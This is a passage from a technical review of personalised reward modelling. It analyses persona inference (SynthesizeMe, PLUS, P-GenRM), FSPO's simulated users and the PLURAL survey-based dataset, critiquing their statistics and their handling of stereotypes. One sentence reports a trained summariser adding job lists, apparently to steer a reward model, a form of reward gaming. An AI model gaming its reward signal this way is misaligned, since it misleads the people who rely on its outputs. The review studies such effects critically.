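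3. From these explanations, the model writes a persona: "Idris is a practical man, probably an engineer. He wants clear steps and has little patience for emotional language."
4. With the persona in its prompt, the model predicts the seven choices again. The system tries ten sets of the correctly predicted choices as examples and keeps the set that works best on the held-out three.

The resulting prompt contains the persona and some of Idris's past choices. A language model can use it to judge new pairs as he would.

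Three held-out choices are a weak check. A set of explanations that leaves the model guessing at random has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. With ten independent sets of that kind, the probability that at least one gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. Real users often supply no more data than Idris. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median user from one of the two sources had seven preference pairs.

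The first step also favours choices that the model would have made anyway. The model has no information about Idris at that point, so it has to rely largely on its default preferences, and the system discards the cases where the model is wrong. If Idris chose a two-line script for requesting a pay rise when the model predicted he would want a long list of considerations, the system discards that choice, although it reveals more about him than the tap does. The last step can recover it only if the persona already suggests that he prefers short answers.

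### Results with real users

The benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, contains data from 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots on their own questions. Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini select questions on which tastes could differ. They then kept only the pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. This removes pairs with an obvious winner, but it also moves the accuracy of any judge without a profile towards 50%, so the scores are not comparable with the 73% that Dong and colleagues reported for PRISM.

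All the labels are first-person. The table gives the share of choices that two Llama models predicted correctly without any fine-tuning.

| What the judge received | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
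| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

With the larger model, providing the persona alone worked no better than providing no information, and the whole gain came from the examples. The persona helped the 8B model more, especially when that model followed persona-writing instructions tuned on the 70B model. The complete system then reached 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM. The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

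On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional choice over the tested range of 2 to 15 choices.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM's participants had written about the AI system they wanted. GPT-4o-mini judged the 70B model's persona a strong match for the same participant's statement in 56% of cases, compared with 46 to 47% for random pairings. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would suit many other users.

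### Several explanations for one choice

People's choices rarely show why they made them. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) imagine someone who asks what to eat and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". This person may want a vegetarian meal, or just like enthusiastic or short answers.

In persona inference, a model takes one preference pair and describes someone who would prefer the chosen response, then someone who would prefer the rejected one. The method does not try to establish why a particular person made the choice. When Llama 3.1 405B wrote the descriptions, GPT-4o judged in 91% of cases that the person described would prefer the intended response. This figure measures only whether a description fits a choice, so a vegetarian persona would count as accurate even if the real annotator had just wanted a short answer.

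The personas inferred from rejected responses are still useful because they describe people whose tastes are overridden when a model is trained on pooled preferences. Three doctoral students rated them about as plausible as the personas inferred from chosen responses, but applicable to fewer users. Balepur and colleagues then trained an 8B Llama model to write answers for a given persona, using only the chosen responses and their personas. According to a model judge, it tailored its answers better than a model trained without personas, and its advantage was largest on the personas inferred from rejected responses. Eight students who wrote their own personas also found its answers clearly more personalised on one set of questions, but only slightly more on another.

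### How much ten choices can reveal

Information theory limits what any method can learn from choices alone. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so ten choices carry at most ten bits, which could in principle distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, types of user.

People also choose inconsistently. If a share e of someone's choices is noise, meaning that they pick the response they would normally like less, each choice carries at most

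1 + e · log₂(e) + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits. For e = 0.25, this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.31, or about 0.19.

| Number of choices | No noise | One in eight is noise | One in four is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (median on Chatbot Arena) | 7 bits | 3.2 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | 4.6 bits | 1.9 bits |
| 22 (median on PRISM) | 22 bits | 10.0 bits | 4.2 bits |

At the highest noise level, ten choices can separate fewer than four equally common types of user. The middle column may be closer to PRISM, where participants' ratings and rankings agreed roughly 78% of the time. People would agree with themselves at that rate if noise affected one choice in eight. But PRISM participants gave both answers within minutes, and their tastes may be less stable over months.

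These are upper limits, because a pair on which nearly everyone agrees reveals very little, and PersonalRewardBench derives several PRISM pairs from one set of ratings, so those pairs partly repeat each other. The limits don't apply to the questions a person asks, which can reveal a job, a hobby or an illness, but those facts may have little to do with which response the person prefers.

A model also loses some information when it condenses choices into text. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues measured this loss in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and wrote a profile of the values behind them. A second model, trained for the task, predicted the person's other ratings from this profile. Suppose the second model's average prediction error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with the earlier ratings themselves, and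 0.93 with the profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.10 and the profile by 0.07, so the profile preserves 70% of the usable information in the ratings.

The actual profiles preserved more than 70% of the information on each of four large datasets, which is a good result for a short text. They were also more informative than demographics, except on political opinion polls. But the raters in one of the four datasets are abstract values rather than people, and the results for PRISM were too noisy to support a conclusion.

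Sorensen and colleagues also used 100 profiles as a simulated population to predict where raters would disagree. The predictions correlated with real disagreement but explained less than a fifth of its variation. Part of the shortfall comes from having only about five human raters per item.

### What the generator fills in

The persona describes Idris's likely job, his preferred format and his attitude to emotional language. Ten noisy choices can't establish all of that, so the model has to rely on its prior knowledge of which traits and tastes usually occur together.

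Suppose all of Idris's recorded questions were practical. The model considers two descriptions of him. Under F, he wants plain facts on every subject. Under W, he wants facts for practical tasks and warmth in personal matters. By Bayes' rule,

P(F | choices) / P(W | choices) = [P(choices | F) / P(choices | W)] × [P(F) / P(W)]

Both descriptions predict the practical choices equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If the model treats F as four times as common as W among people who like numbered steps, F is still four times as likely as W after all ten choices. This assumption then appears in the persona as a fact about Idris. When he asks what to write to a friend whose father has died, a simulator using the persona chooses a checklist over a warm draft.

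Stereotypes can return in this way even when the system never receives demographic data. Balepur and colleagues told their models to infer broad traits and avoid protected attributes such as race, but "probably an engineer" would satisfy that instruction and still carry associations. Sorensen and colleagues warn that when several values fit someone's ratings, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Before training, an older summarising system, *RLPF* (2024), sometimes filled gaps with prior knowledge, and its summaries of people's viewing histories mentioned popular films such as *The Godfather* that were not in the history.

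An inference about a group can also be correct. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped respondents to an opinion poll by value profile, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the models were not given anyone's ideology. In their toxicity data, the groups did not match demographic categories. The risk is that a generator given a profile containing the word "conservative" will then apply the exaggerated differences that Chen and colleagues measured.

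With more informative choices, the inferred profile would depend less on prior knowledge. If a quarter of Idris's choices are noise, each choice of a warm response to a personal question is three times as likely under W as under F (0.75 against 0.25). One such choice reduces the odds for F from 4:1 to 4:3, and a second reduces them to 4:9, which favours W. Two well-chosen comparisons would do more to correct the persona than another ten about household repairs.

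### Training the model that writes the profile

In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train the model that writes the persona, whereas SynthesizeMe leaves that model unchanged and searches for a good prompt. In their system, PLUS, a summariser reads a user's earlier conversations and writes a short text, z, which a reward model uses to score new responses. The summariser's reward is the Bradley–Terry penalty with its sign reversed, calculated from scores that depend on z, so a summary gets a higher reward when it helps the reward model predict what the user chose. PLUS trains the two models alternately, and each adapts to the other.

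Training the summariser made the biggest difference with artificial users. In one dataset, half the users prefer to talk about cats and half about dogs. The untrained summariser described one user as preferring "short, factual information", while the trained one identified the user's interest in cats. Training raised accuracy from 59.9% to 69.4% on artificial users who value either helpfulness or honesty. Summaries by the much larger GPT-4o gave 59.3%.

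The gain with real people was much smaller. On new conversations by PRISM participants who were in the training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices correctly, compared with 59.8% for an ordinary reward model. Nam and colleagues report poor results for participants who were not in the training data. They also report a 72% win rate for GPT-4o with PLUS summaries over GPT-4o without them, but a reward model rather than the participants chose the winners, based on preferences the participants had stated in a survey.

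A summary rewarded for its usefulness to another model may not describe the person faithfully. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on job recommendation, the summariser sometimes added a list of jobs the user might like, apparently because this could steer the reward model towards the right answer. One version of the reward also led it to overemphasise trends in the user's activity at the expense of other information.

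### How much personalisation adds

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results on PersonalRewardBench. Its reward model reads a sample of a user's past choices and writes a new profile for each question, so it could describe Idris differently when he asks about a tap than when he asks about a bereavement. The model then turns the profile into weighted criteria and scores each response against them. FSPO also has a model predict a description of the user before it answers.

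Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples by OpenAI's o3. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions and criteria that covered the user's stated preferences, and finished training on harder pairs. The best configuration scores every response 24 times, 16 times using profiles of the user and eight times using the preferences of similar users, and combines the results. All the models below are versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

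| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe prompts | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with 24 runs | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The ordinary reward model has no information about who is judging, yet it accounts for more than half of the total improvement over the untrained judge on Chatbot Arena and about 70% on PRISM. Pooled training contributed a similar share in PRISM-X. P-GenRM improves on the ordinary model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, or by 8.7 and 4.8 with 24 runs.

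We can't attribute all of those points to personalisation, because P-GenRM also reasons before scoring and has had much more elaborate training. Isolating the effect of personalisation would require a model with the same training but no access to users' histories. A cleaner comparison is between the ordinary reward model with and without SynthesizeMe prompts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding the prompts raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 0.4 on PRISM. In Ryan and colleagues' own tests with the 8B model, the changes were +1.4 and about −1.5. All four changes are small enough to be due to chance.

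Zhang and colleagues also gave o3 different facts about participants in a 15% sample of PRISM, without training it:

| What o3 used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 62.4% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| A persona it inferred first | 64.0% |
| The user's statement of how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| The persona, the statement and the user's ratings of what matters in an answer | 66.2% |

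An inferred persona added 1.6 points here, about as much as one short statement from the user. On the benchmark's harder PRISM pairs, the full prompting procedure raised o3's score from 56.3% to 63.9%, but it also made o3 write explicit criteria, which might help even if they reflected someone else's preferences. On PRISM, personalisation therefore probably adds a few points at most to a well-trained reward model. That average could hide a larger benefit for people with unusual tastes. When Zhang and colleagues grouped users by inferred preferences, P-GenRM was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones, but they did not report results for users who often disagree with the majority.

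### Written profiles and learned vectors

A system can also represent a person as a vector, a list of numbers fitted to their choices. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method these papers usually compare against, produces 512 numbers per user in the version Nam and colleagues tested. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate a much shorter vector, which holds a person's weights over reward functions.

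Neither written profiles nor learned codes are consistently more accurate. With an 8B model, SynthesizeMe prompts beat VPL on Chatbot Arena (61.6% against 54.9%) but lost on PRISM (55.2% against 58.2%), although VPL had the advantage of training on other people's choices. PLUS beat VPL by 2.5 points on PRISM participants who were in its training data. In PRISM-X, participants using live chatbots preferred the version that used a learned code to the one that used written descriptions.

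Text profiles have a clearer advantage over vectors when the subject or the model is new. After training only on users who liked cats or dogs, PLUS predicted preferences between birds and rabbits with 94% accuracy, while VPL fell to 45%, about chance. A developer can also copy a written profile into a different model's prompt, whereas a vector works only with the model trained to use it. SynthesizeMe prompts improved on a plain judge in 12 of 14 tests with Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, and even prompts written by a 3B Llama helped GPT-4o-mini.

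A reward model may not use a written profile as a human reader would expect. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by showing Gemini two value profiles and a set of ratings predicted from one of them, then asking which profile it was. Gemini chose correctly in 80 to 96% of cases, with the lowest score on PRISM. The predictions therefore mostly followed the meaning of the text.

A readable profile also allows the person to correct it. Idris could delete the remark about emotional language in a few seconds, which he could not do if his profile were 512 numbers, and his correction would be more useful than several further comparisons. Both Nam and colleagues and Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting users edit their profiles. Readability also creates a privacy risk, because a profile can expose guesses about someone's politics or values that the person never chose to disclose. Sorensen and colleagues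 therefore suggest that people might instead write their own profiles, for example through an interview, and decide what to reveal.

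## FSPO: training on synthetic users and testing on real ones

For *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues trained a small chat model entirely on simulated users, then tested it with 50 real people, who preferred its answers to the untrained model's 68% of the time. This is some of the most direct evidence that simulated choices can improve a model for real users, although it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from personalisation. Tests with people are still uncommon in this field. For example, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, evaluates its method only on constructed or simulated users, including those of PersonalLLM.

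### Each user as a separate task

FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation, where "few-shot" means that the model learns from a handful of examples. Whereas pooled training treats everyone's labels as one task, FSPO makes each user a separate task, and the model practises on many users so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Researchers call this approach meta-learning. Each training step has three parts:

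1. The program picks a simulated user and puts a few of that user's choices, usually eight, in the model's prompt.
2. It adds a new question for which the user's preferred response is known.
3. Training makes that response more probable, compared with the rejected one.

In the paper's example, a user preferred taking the children to a museum over going on a bar crawl. When this user asks for a five-day trip to Mexico, the model should favour a family holiday on the Riviera Maya over the nightlife of Cancún. Another user may label the same pair of responses the opposite way, so the model can fit both labels only by using each user's example preferences.

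Training minimises the average of the following penalty over users, examples and new questions:

(h − 1/(2β))²

h = ln[π(y_w | x, E) / π_ref(y_w | x, E)] − ln[π(y_l | x, E) / π_ref(y_l | x, E)]

Here x is the question, E the user's earlier choices, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability before this stage of training. The quantity h measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. With the recommended β of 0.005, the target for h is 100. The penalty is zero when h is 100 and 1,600 when h is 60 or 140. This penalty, known as IPO, rises again once h passes the target, whereas the Bradley–Terry penalty keeps falling as h grows.

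In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. During training, it produces several descriptions from the user's choices, and the one closest in meaning to the true persona counts as preferred. In the published example, the true persona is a 53-year-old North American travel blogger who likes dark humour and is interested in living in a van. The model described a thoughtful nature lover who values human connection over technology, and recommended volunteering in a community garden. Singh and colleagues regard this as a match, but the fit is loose, and the description would suit many other people.

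### Building the population

The main dataset, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas. Singh and colleagues generated 30 personas for each combination of age, place and gender. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Some are general, such as a request for a podcast, and others fit one of the three traits, such as a question about retirement for an older person or breast cancer screening for a woman. Matching questions to personas is more natural than pairing them at random, as PERSONA does, but it makes it easier for a model to guess a user's opinions from the topic.

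Repeated sampling from one model produced nearly identical responses, so the researchers first had a model list different viewpoints on a question and then write a response from each one. For someone who wants to learn to cook, the viewpoints include watching a video, using a recipe book and taking a class. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between ten responses to the same question was 0.94 with ordinary sampling, 0.78 with viewpoints, and 0.71 when several models wrote the responses.

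A language model then read each persona and chose between two responses. It judged every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where its choice changed. This precaution is sensible because position strongly affected GPT-4o's rankings in PRISM-X. But it also tends to discard pairs on which a persona has only a slight preference, so the remaining choices are more clear-cut than many that real people make. The researchers applied the same filter when they measured win rates with simulated users.

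### Filling the gaps in a profile

Many profiles contain nothing relevant to a given choice, a problem that Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. FSPO invents the missing preference and adds it to the profile. One persona in the paper is a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals. She has to choose between two answers about starting a career in digital marketing. Response A suggests working for small businesses and charities, and response B suggests building her own website. Her profile doesn't show which she would prefer, so GPT-4o picks A at random and adds to her profile that she "prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities". It repeats this with other pairs, and a model then relabels all of her pairs using the finished profile.

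To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same pairs ten times at a temperature of 1 and calculated the entropy of the labels. If p is the probability that it picks A, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) for a coin toss and zero for a choice that never varies. Refinement reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.13. If every label had the average entropy, GPT-4o would have picked its more frequent answer about 66% of the time before refinement and 97% afterwards.

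The random choice could also counteract the generator's default preferences. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues argue that refined profiles can express any combination of choices, including ones that a language model would not associate with such a person. PERSONA has no comparable safeguard, since the tailored response is always labelled as preferred. However, the safeguard applies only when GPT-4o judges that the profile doesn't indicate a preference. If it assumes that a 70-year-old would prefer a recipe book to a video, the stereotype determines the label. According to the main text, GPT-4o also makes the random choice itself, and a language model told to choose at random may still favour one answer. The paper doesn't report how evenly these choices were split.

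Even perfectly random choices would not reproduce how common each taste is among real people, because a coin toss gives half the population a preference that perhaps one person in ten holds. The refined personas are also far more consistent than real people. The invented figures below illustrate how much a model should conclude from a single choice in each of three populations.

| Population | Share with a given taste | How often their choices show it | Chance that someone has the taste after one such choice |
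|---|---|---|---|
| Refined personas | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| People, common taste | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| People, rare taste | 10% | 75% | 25% |

The last column assumes that people without the taste make the same choice by mistake at the corresponding rate, 3% or 25%. After one choice, a model trained only on the refined personas would put the probability that a person has the rare taste near 100%, when that probability should still be low. As in Idris's inferred profile, refinement can also turn one choice into a general trait, such as the woman's new preference for "hands-on experiences".

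### Diversity with consistency

Singh and colleagues say that users in synthetic preference data should differ from one another but each be consistent, a rule that comes from research on meta-learning. If nearly all users preferred the same response to every question, a model could learn those responses and ignore the examples of each user's choices. The examples also wouldn't help the model predict a user's other choices if that user chose erratically.

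The researchers also wanted users to have something in common, so that a model could apply what it learned about one user to another. They calculated how often users' labels differed and regenerated the data when disagreement was too high. They don't say how much disagreement was too high or compare the rate with how often real people disagree, so it is unclear whether regenerating the data made the population more or less realistic.

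Regeneration could also remove users with unusual tastes. Suppose 90 users share the same tastes and ten have the opposite ones. Each of the ten disagrees with about 90% of the users, while each of the 90 disagrees with about 10%. A filter on disagreement would mark the minority as faulty data. Singh and colleagues do not explain whether they replaced individual users or whole batches, which would affect how serious this problem is.

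The evidence for the rule itself is indirect. In the measurements, viewpoints made the responses more varied and refinement made the labels more consistent. But Singh and colleagues do not report training a model without these steps and testing it on people, so it is unknown how much these steps contributed to the human result.

### The idea borrowed from robotics

The idea that the simulated users should be varied comes from domain randomisation, a method for training robots in simulation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, although its training included no real images. They reasoned that if the simulations vary enough, the real world will look to the model like "just another variation".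 FSPO uses simulated users instead of simulated scenes, in the hope that a real person will look to the model like another simulated user.

In Tobin and colleagues' experiment, however, the random textures didn't affect the correct answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises this by describing an image as depending on a relevant property x, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant one e, such as its texture. Because the correct label doesn't depend on e, training with many values of e teaches the network to ignore it. By contrast, the correct label does depend on a user's taste, so the model has to infer that taste.

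Robots with a memory are a better parallel. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) discusses control programs that use past events to adapt to their surroundings, and that work on physical machines without further training. A walking robot, for example, could detect that its feet are slipping and shorten its steps. FSPO's examples similarly let a fixed model adjust to the person it is serving.

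The analogy is weakest on coverage. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* explains that engineers usually build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it before they randomise anything, so that the random versions include the real one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes earlier work that repeatedly adjusts the range of simulations by comparing the robot's behaviour in simulation and reality. Singh and colleagues report neither kind of calibration against people, and nobody has a measurement of the range of human tastes comparable to an engineer's measurement of a floor's friction.

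Other experiments give reason to doubt that simulated users cover that range. Mehri and colleagues found that simulators miss some real behaviours and produce others that real users do not show. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people using AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style and too positive in their feedback, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. These experiments mostly concern conversation, whereas FSPO needs only choices between responses, so the gap between its simulated users and real ones may be smaller. FSPO could also tolerate some unrealistic users, as long as realistic ones are among them.

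### Results with simulated users

Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on simulated users and questions that were not in its training data. GPT-4o was given each user's persona and compared the trained model's answer with the original model's.

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in its prompt | 63.2% |
| Supervised training with the user's choices | 62.8% |
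| VPL (a learned vector for each user) | 67.3% |
| Pooled preference training (IPO) | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a predicted description | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona in its prompt | 90.9% |

The main text refers to "1500 real users" at this point, which is a mistake, because all of them are simulated.

Pooled training, which used no information about the user, raised the win rate to 22.4 points above an even split. FSPO raised it by a further 10.2 points, and the predicted description added another 7.7, bringing the model almost level with one given the true persona. That is impressive for a description based on eight choices, but the personas were unusually easy to infer because refinement had added preferences that the choices would reveal.

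| Choices shown to the model | Win rate | | Share of each user's training data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | | 10% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 69.3% | | 25% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 72.1% | | 50% | 78.3% |
| 8 | 82.6% | | 100% | 82.6% |

With four choices from a user, FSPO did no better than pooled training, which needs none. Its advantage appeared only with eight, and the improvement from four to eight was larger than from one to four. This matters for real services, where many people will never make eight explicit choices. The figures for training data also rise overall, but not at every step as the main text claims.

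Singh and colleagues trained FSPO on simulated users who wanted positive, negative, short or long reviews of films and books, then tested it on users who wanted combinations, such as short and negative. The win rate was 80.4% for the familiar types and 73.6% for the combinations. Some skill transferred, but these users differed only in sentiment and length, which are both obvious. In a third task, which matched explanations to a user's education, adding the examples to the original model's prompt gave win rates of 92.4% and 81.4% on the easy and hard versions, so a model can do well with simulated users without special training.

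### Fifty people

For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. The system used those choices to select personalised answers to 11 more questions, and the participant compared each with a baseline answer. The instructions asked participants to choose the response they personally preferred and found most helpful, so the labels are first-person.

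In the 2026 conference version of *FSPO*, 50 participants preferred FSPO to the original Llama model in 68.2% of comparisons, and to a supervised model trained on the varied viewpoints in 72.3%. An earlier version reported 71.2% and 72.3% with 25 participants. If the 50 include the first 25, the 25 added participants preferred FSPO to the original model about 65% of the time. The human results are lower than the corresponding win rate with simulated users, as one would expect if training and testing on the same kind of user inflates the score.

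To remove some irrelevant differences, the researchers told the original model to write about 250 words, FSPO's average, in paragraphs without special formatting. They also made sure that paired answers offered the same number of viewpoints. Controlling length is a strength, because fine-tuning's longer answers complicated the results of PRISM-X. The drawback is that participants did not see the original model's usual style of answer and could not ask their own questions.

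The study reports no comparison with pooled preference training using real people, in either the main text or the appendix. FSPO's training could have taught the model to give everyone more specific or helpful advice, and participants might have preferred that advice regardless of their nine choices. In simulation, pooled training alone achieved a 72.4% win rate against the original model, higher than FSPO achieved with people. The supervised baseline doesn't rule out this explanation, because it learned to imitate responses and had no training on which of two responses a user prefers. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had people compare pooled and personalised training directly and found a small difference.

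The team could also have shown each participant some answers written for a person with different choices. This would have taken little extra work, since a diagram of the study shows that they generated answers in advance for all 512 (2⁹) possible patterns of the nine choices. If participants had liked the mismatched answers just as much, the 68.2% would reflect better answers in general, whereas a lower rating would have indicated that personalisation contributed.

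The significance test is also hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues report a p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹ from a one-sided binomial test, which assumes that all comparisons are independent. But one person's answers are likely to be related, since someone who likes FSPO's style may choose it every time, and the calculation does not appear to allow for this. It is also unclear how many comparisons the test includes, because 375 wins in 550 independent comparisons (68.2%) would give a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁷.

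Allowing for repeated answers widens the uncertainty without removing the effect. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between two answers by the same person is ρ, the effective number of independent answers is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 550 answers, 11 per person, and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same person, the effective sample size is about 183. The 95% interval for the win rate would then be roughly 61% to 75%, instead of 64% to 72%. In the most extreme case, each person would always favour the same system, and the result would be equivalent to 34 people out of 50 preferring FSPO, which still gives a p-value of about 0.008. The participants probably did prefer FSPO to the original model, but it is less certain why.

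### PRISM and questions about values

In a second test on human data, reported in an appendix, Singh and colleagues trained a model with FSPO on PRISM and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the response a participant preferred than to the one they rejected. It did so for 82.8% of pairs, compared with 61.7% for pooled preference training. Because the training data came from real people's choices, this result is evidence for the method, not for the simulated data.

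The 21-point difference is far larger than other researchers have found. On PersonalRewardBench's PRISM pairs, Zhang and colleagues improved on an ordinary reward model by at most 4.8 points. Ryan and colleagues selected those pairs to be difficult, so the scores are not directly comparable. But 82.8% is also higher than the roughly 78% of cases in which PRISM participants' ratings matched their own rankings.

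One possible explanation is that the examples overlap with the test, since several PRISM pairs can come from one set of ratings. If the examples show that a participant preferred A to B and B to C, the model can work out that she preferred A to C without learning anything about her taste. The appendix's one-paragraph description of the experiment does not explain how the researchers separated examples from test pairs, so readers cannot rule this out. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which also treats each user as a separate learning task, gives more detail. It splits 1,287 PRISM participants in half, trains on one half and tests how well the model adapts to the other.

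PRISM is also the only part of the work that involves many questions about values. Singh and colleagues deliberately left such questions out of Roleplay and the human study. They argue that reinforcing someone's taste in travel is harmless, but reinforcing political opinions could create echo chambers or amplify harmful views. That is a defensible choice for a first study, but the 50 participants' choices concerned everyday recommendations, so they provide no evidence that FSPO's simulated users represent religious or political disagreement.

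## PLURAL: invented personas compared with survey respondents

PLURAL, a dataset from Cornell University, bases its simulated users on real people's answers to questions about values, whereas FSPO's users are invented. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two kinds of source for one country, India. With similar amounts of data, answers from 100 real people reduced a model's error by 18.1%, while about 1,300 invented personas reduced it by 7%. This is evidence for basing personas on real answers, but the two datasets differed in several other ways, and the error measures how closely the model matches a country's average values, not how well it predicts anyone's choices between responses.

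### From a survey answer to a preference pair

The Integrated Values Survey combines two long-running surveys, with answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. PLURAL uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, sampled to match their country's mix of sex, age and education.

The survey's questions form 59 groups. Agarwal and colleagues kept the 41 that concern what people ought to do or pursue, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped questions about facts and personal habits, such as whether elections are fair. For each person and each group of questions, the process has two steps:

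1. A language model reads the person's demographics, the questions and the person's answers. It writes five "triplets", each made up of a request for advice, a short preferred response that fits the answers, and a short rejected response that takes a contrasting position.
2. A second prompt has a model expand both responses into full-length answers that keep their positions.

In one published triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred response advises against it and recommends reporting the danger through official channels.

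GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 each do a randomly assigned share of the writing, to limit the influence of any one model. The paper reports about 500,000 triplets, although 2,000 people × 41 groups × 5 comes to 410,000.

As in PERSONA, no person chooses between the two responses. But both of PLURAL's responses argue for a position and go through the same expansion, so a reward model can't identify the preferred one from signs of tailoring. The respondent's survey answer also determines which response is labelled as preferred. The generator still has to infer what that answer implies in a new situation. For example, someone who told an interviewer that she would never join an unofficial strike might change her mind after two accidents. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers, but this didn't test whether the respondents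 would have agreed.

### Measuring the error

For each of five countries, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B on that country's pairs, using DPO. They then gave it 900 dilemmas, 100 for each of nine cultural dimensions. One dilemma asks whether to pay equal bonuses or reward performance. GPT-5 Mini scored every answer from 1 to 7, and the error is

MAE = (|m_1 − c_1| + … + |m_9 − c_9|) / 9

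where m_k is the model's average score on dimension k and c_k is the country's score.

The country scores come from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Using a separate study prevents a model from doing well just by reproducing its training survey, but managers may differ from the general population. A country average also hides disagreement within the country, so a model that gave everyone in India the average Indian manager's answer would have zero error.

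### The comparison for India

The invented personas came from PersonaHub, the database that Zollo and colleagues used for their written profiles. Agarwal and colleagues selected about 1,300 personas containing the string "india" and ran them through the same two steps, with five triplets per persona. They report about 5,500 pairs, although five for each of 1,300 personas would be 6,500. They trained one model on about 5,000 of these pairs and another on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from PLURAL's Indian data.

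| Training data | People behind it | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub, about 5,000 pairs | About 1,300 invented | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 pairs | 100 real | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all 18,096 pairs | The same 100 | 0.943 | −27.7% |

Thirteen times as many personas produced less than half the improvement, so the extra personas did not make up for whatever the survey data contributed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the real answers made the difference, but the choice of topics could also explain it. Every PLURAL pair starts from a question about values, as the test does, whereas the generator could choose any subject that seemed to suit a PersonaHub persona. Giving the invented personas the same 41 groups of questions, and letting the model make up their answers, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

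The personas may also have been a poor sample of Indians. A search for "india" can match "Indiana", and the paper describes no step to remove such cases. PLURAL's respondents matched the population on three characteristics, but the PersonaHub personas were not balanced. Each real person supplied about 50 pairs, compared with about four for each invented persona. The published results for this comparison have no margins of error.

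Much of the improvement may not be specific to India. The five country models were only 0.089 points apart on average, although the countries are 0.494 points apart. If the Indian model is typical, a model trained on another country's data would have an error for India of at most about 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032. It would therefore achieve at least three quarters of the full improvement without any Indian data. Agarwal and colleagues note that Brazil is a stricter test, because India is closer to the global average and a model can improve there by becoming more generic. However, they ran the PersonaHub comparison only for India.

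### What the human evaluators judged

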